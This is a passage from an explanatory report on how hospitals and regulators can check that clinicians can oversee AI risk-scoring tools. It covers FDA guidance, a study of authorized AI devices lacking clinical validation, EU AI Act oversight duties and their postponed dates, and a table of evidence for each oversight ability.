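For less urgent software, tests could support the claim that clinicians can review the basis for a score. The evidence should include a check that the explanation is faithful, since a plausible snippet is not the basis for the score if the model never used it. It should also show that, in the time they normally have, clinicians reject planted errors and open the source notes. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended patients, the required inputs, the development data, the validation results and the known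 limitations. Silent running can provide local validation results.

A hospital should not take FDA authorization as proof that a system helps patients. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports on an analysis of 1,357 authorized AI devices. Researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness, and only 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials.

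### Human oversight in the European Union

As Jung notes, the EU's AI Act treats AI-based clinical decision support as high-risk. The Act requires such systems to have suitable interfaces so that people can oversee them. Article 13 covers the information providers must give users, and Article 14 covers oversight.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, so it should apply to most risk models that count as medical devices.

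Article 14 describes what the people overseeing a system must be able to do. Most of its requirements correspond to something researchers can measure, though it doesn't prescribe a test.

| What overseers must be able to do | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits | Staff can name the outcome, the time period and the patients for whom the model works badly |
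| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | The rate at which they keep a right judgment when shown a wrong score, measured under a realistic time limit and again after months of use |
| Interpret its output correctly | Right answers to questions about what a score and its explanation mean |
| Disregard or override it | Overrides in simulation and in live logs, with reasons and outcomes |
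| Stop it | A simulation in which the system fails and staff have to switch it off and continue without it |

A usability survey would not be enough for the second row, because clinicians can feel more confident without being more accurate. The evidence should also come from the people who will oversee the AI. If nurses receive the alerts at night, results from testing senior physicians don't show that the hospital has adequate oversight.
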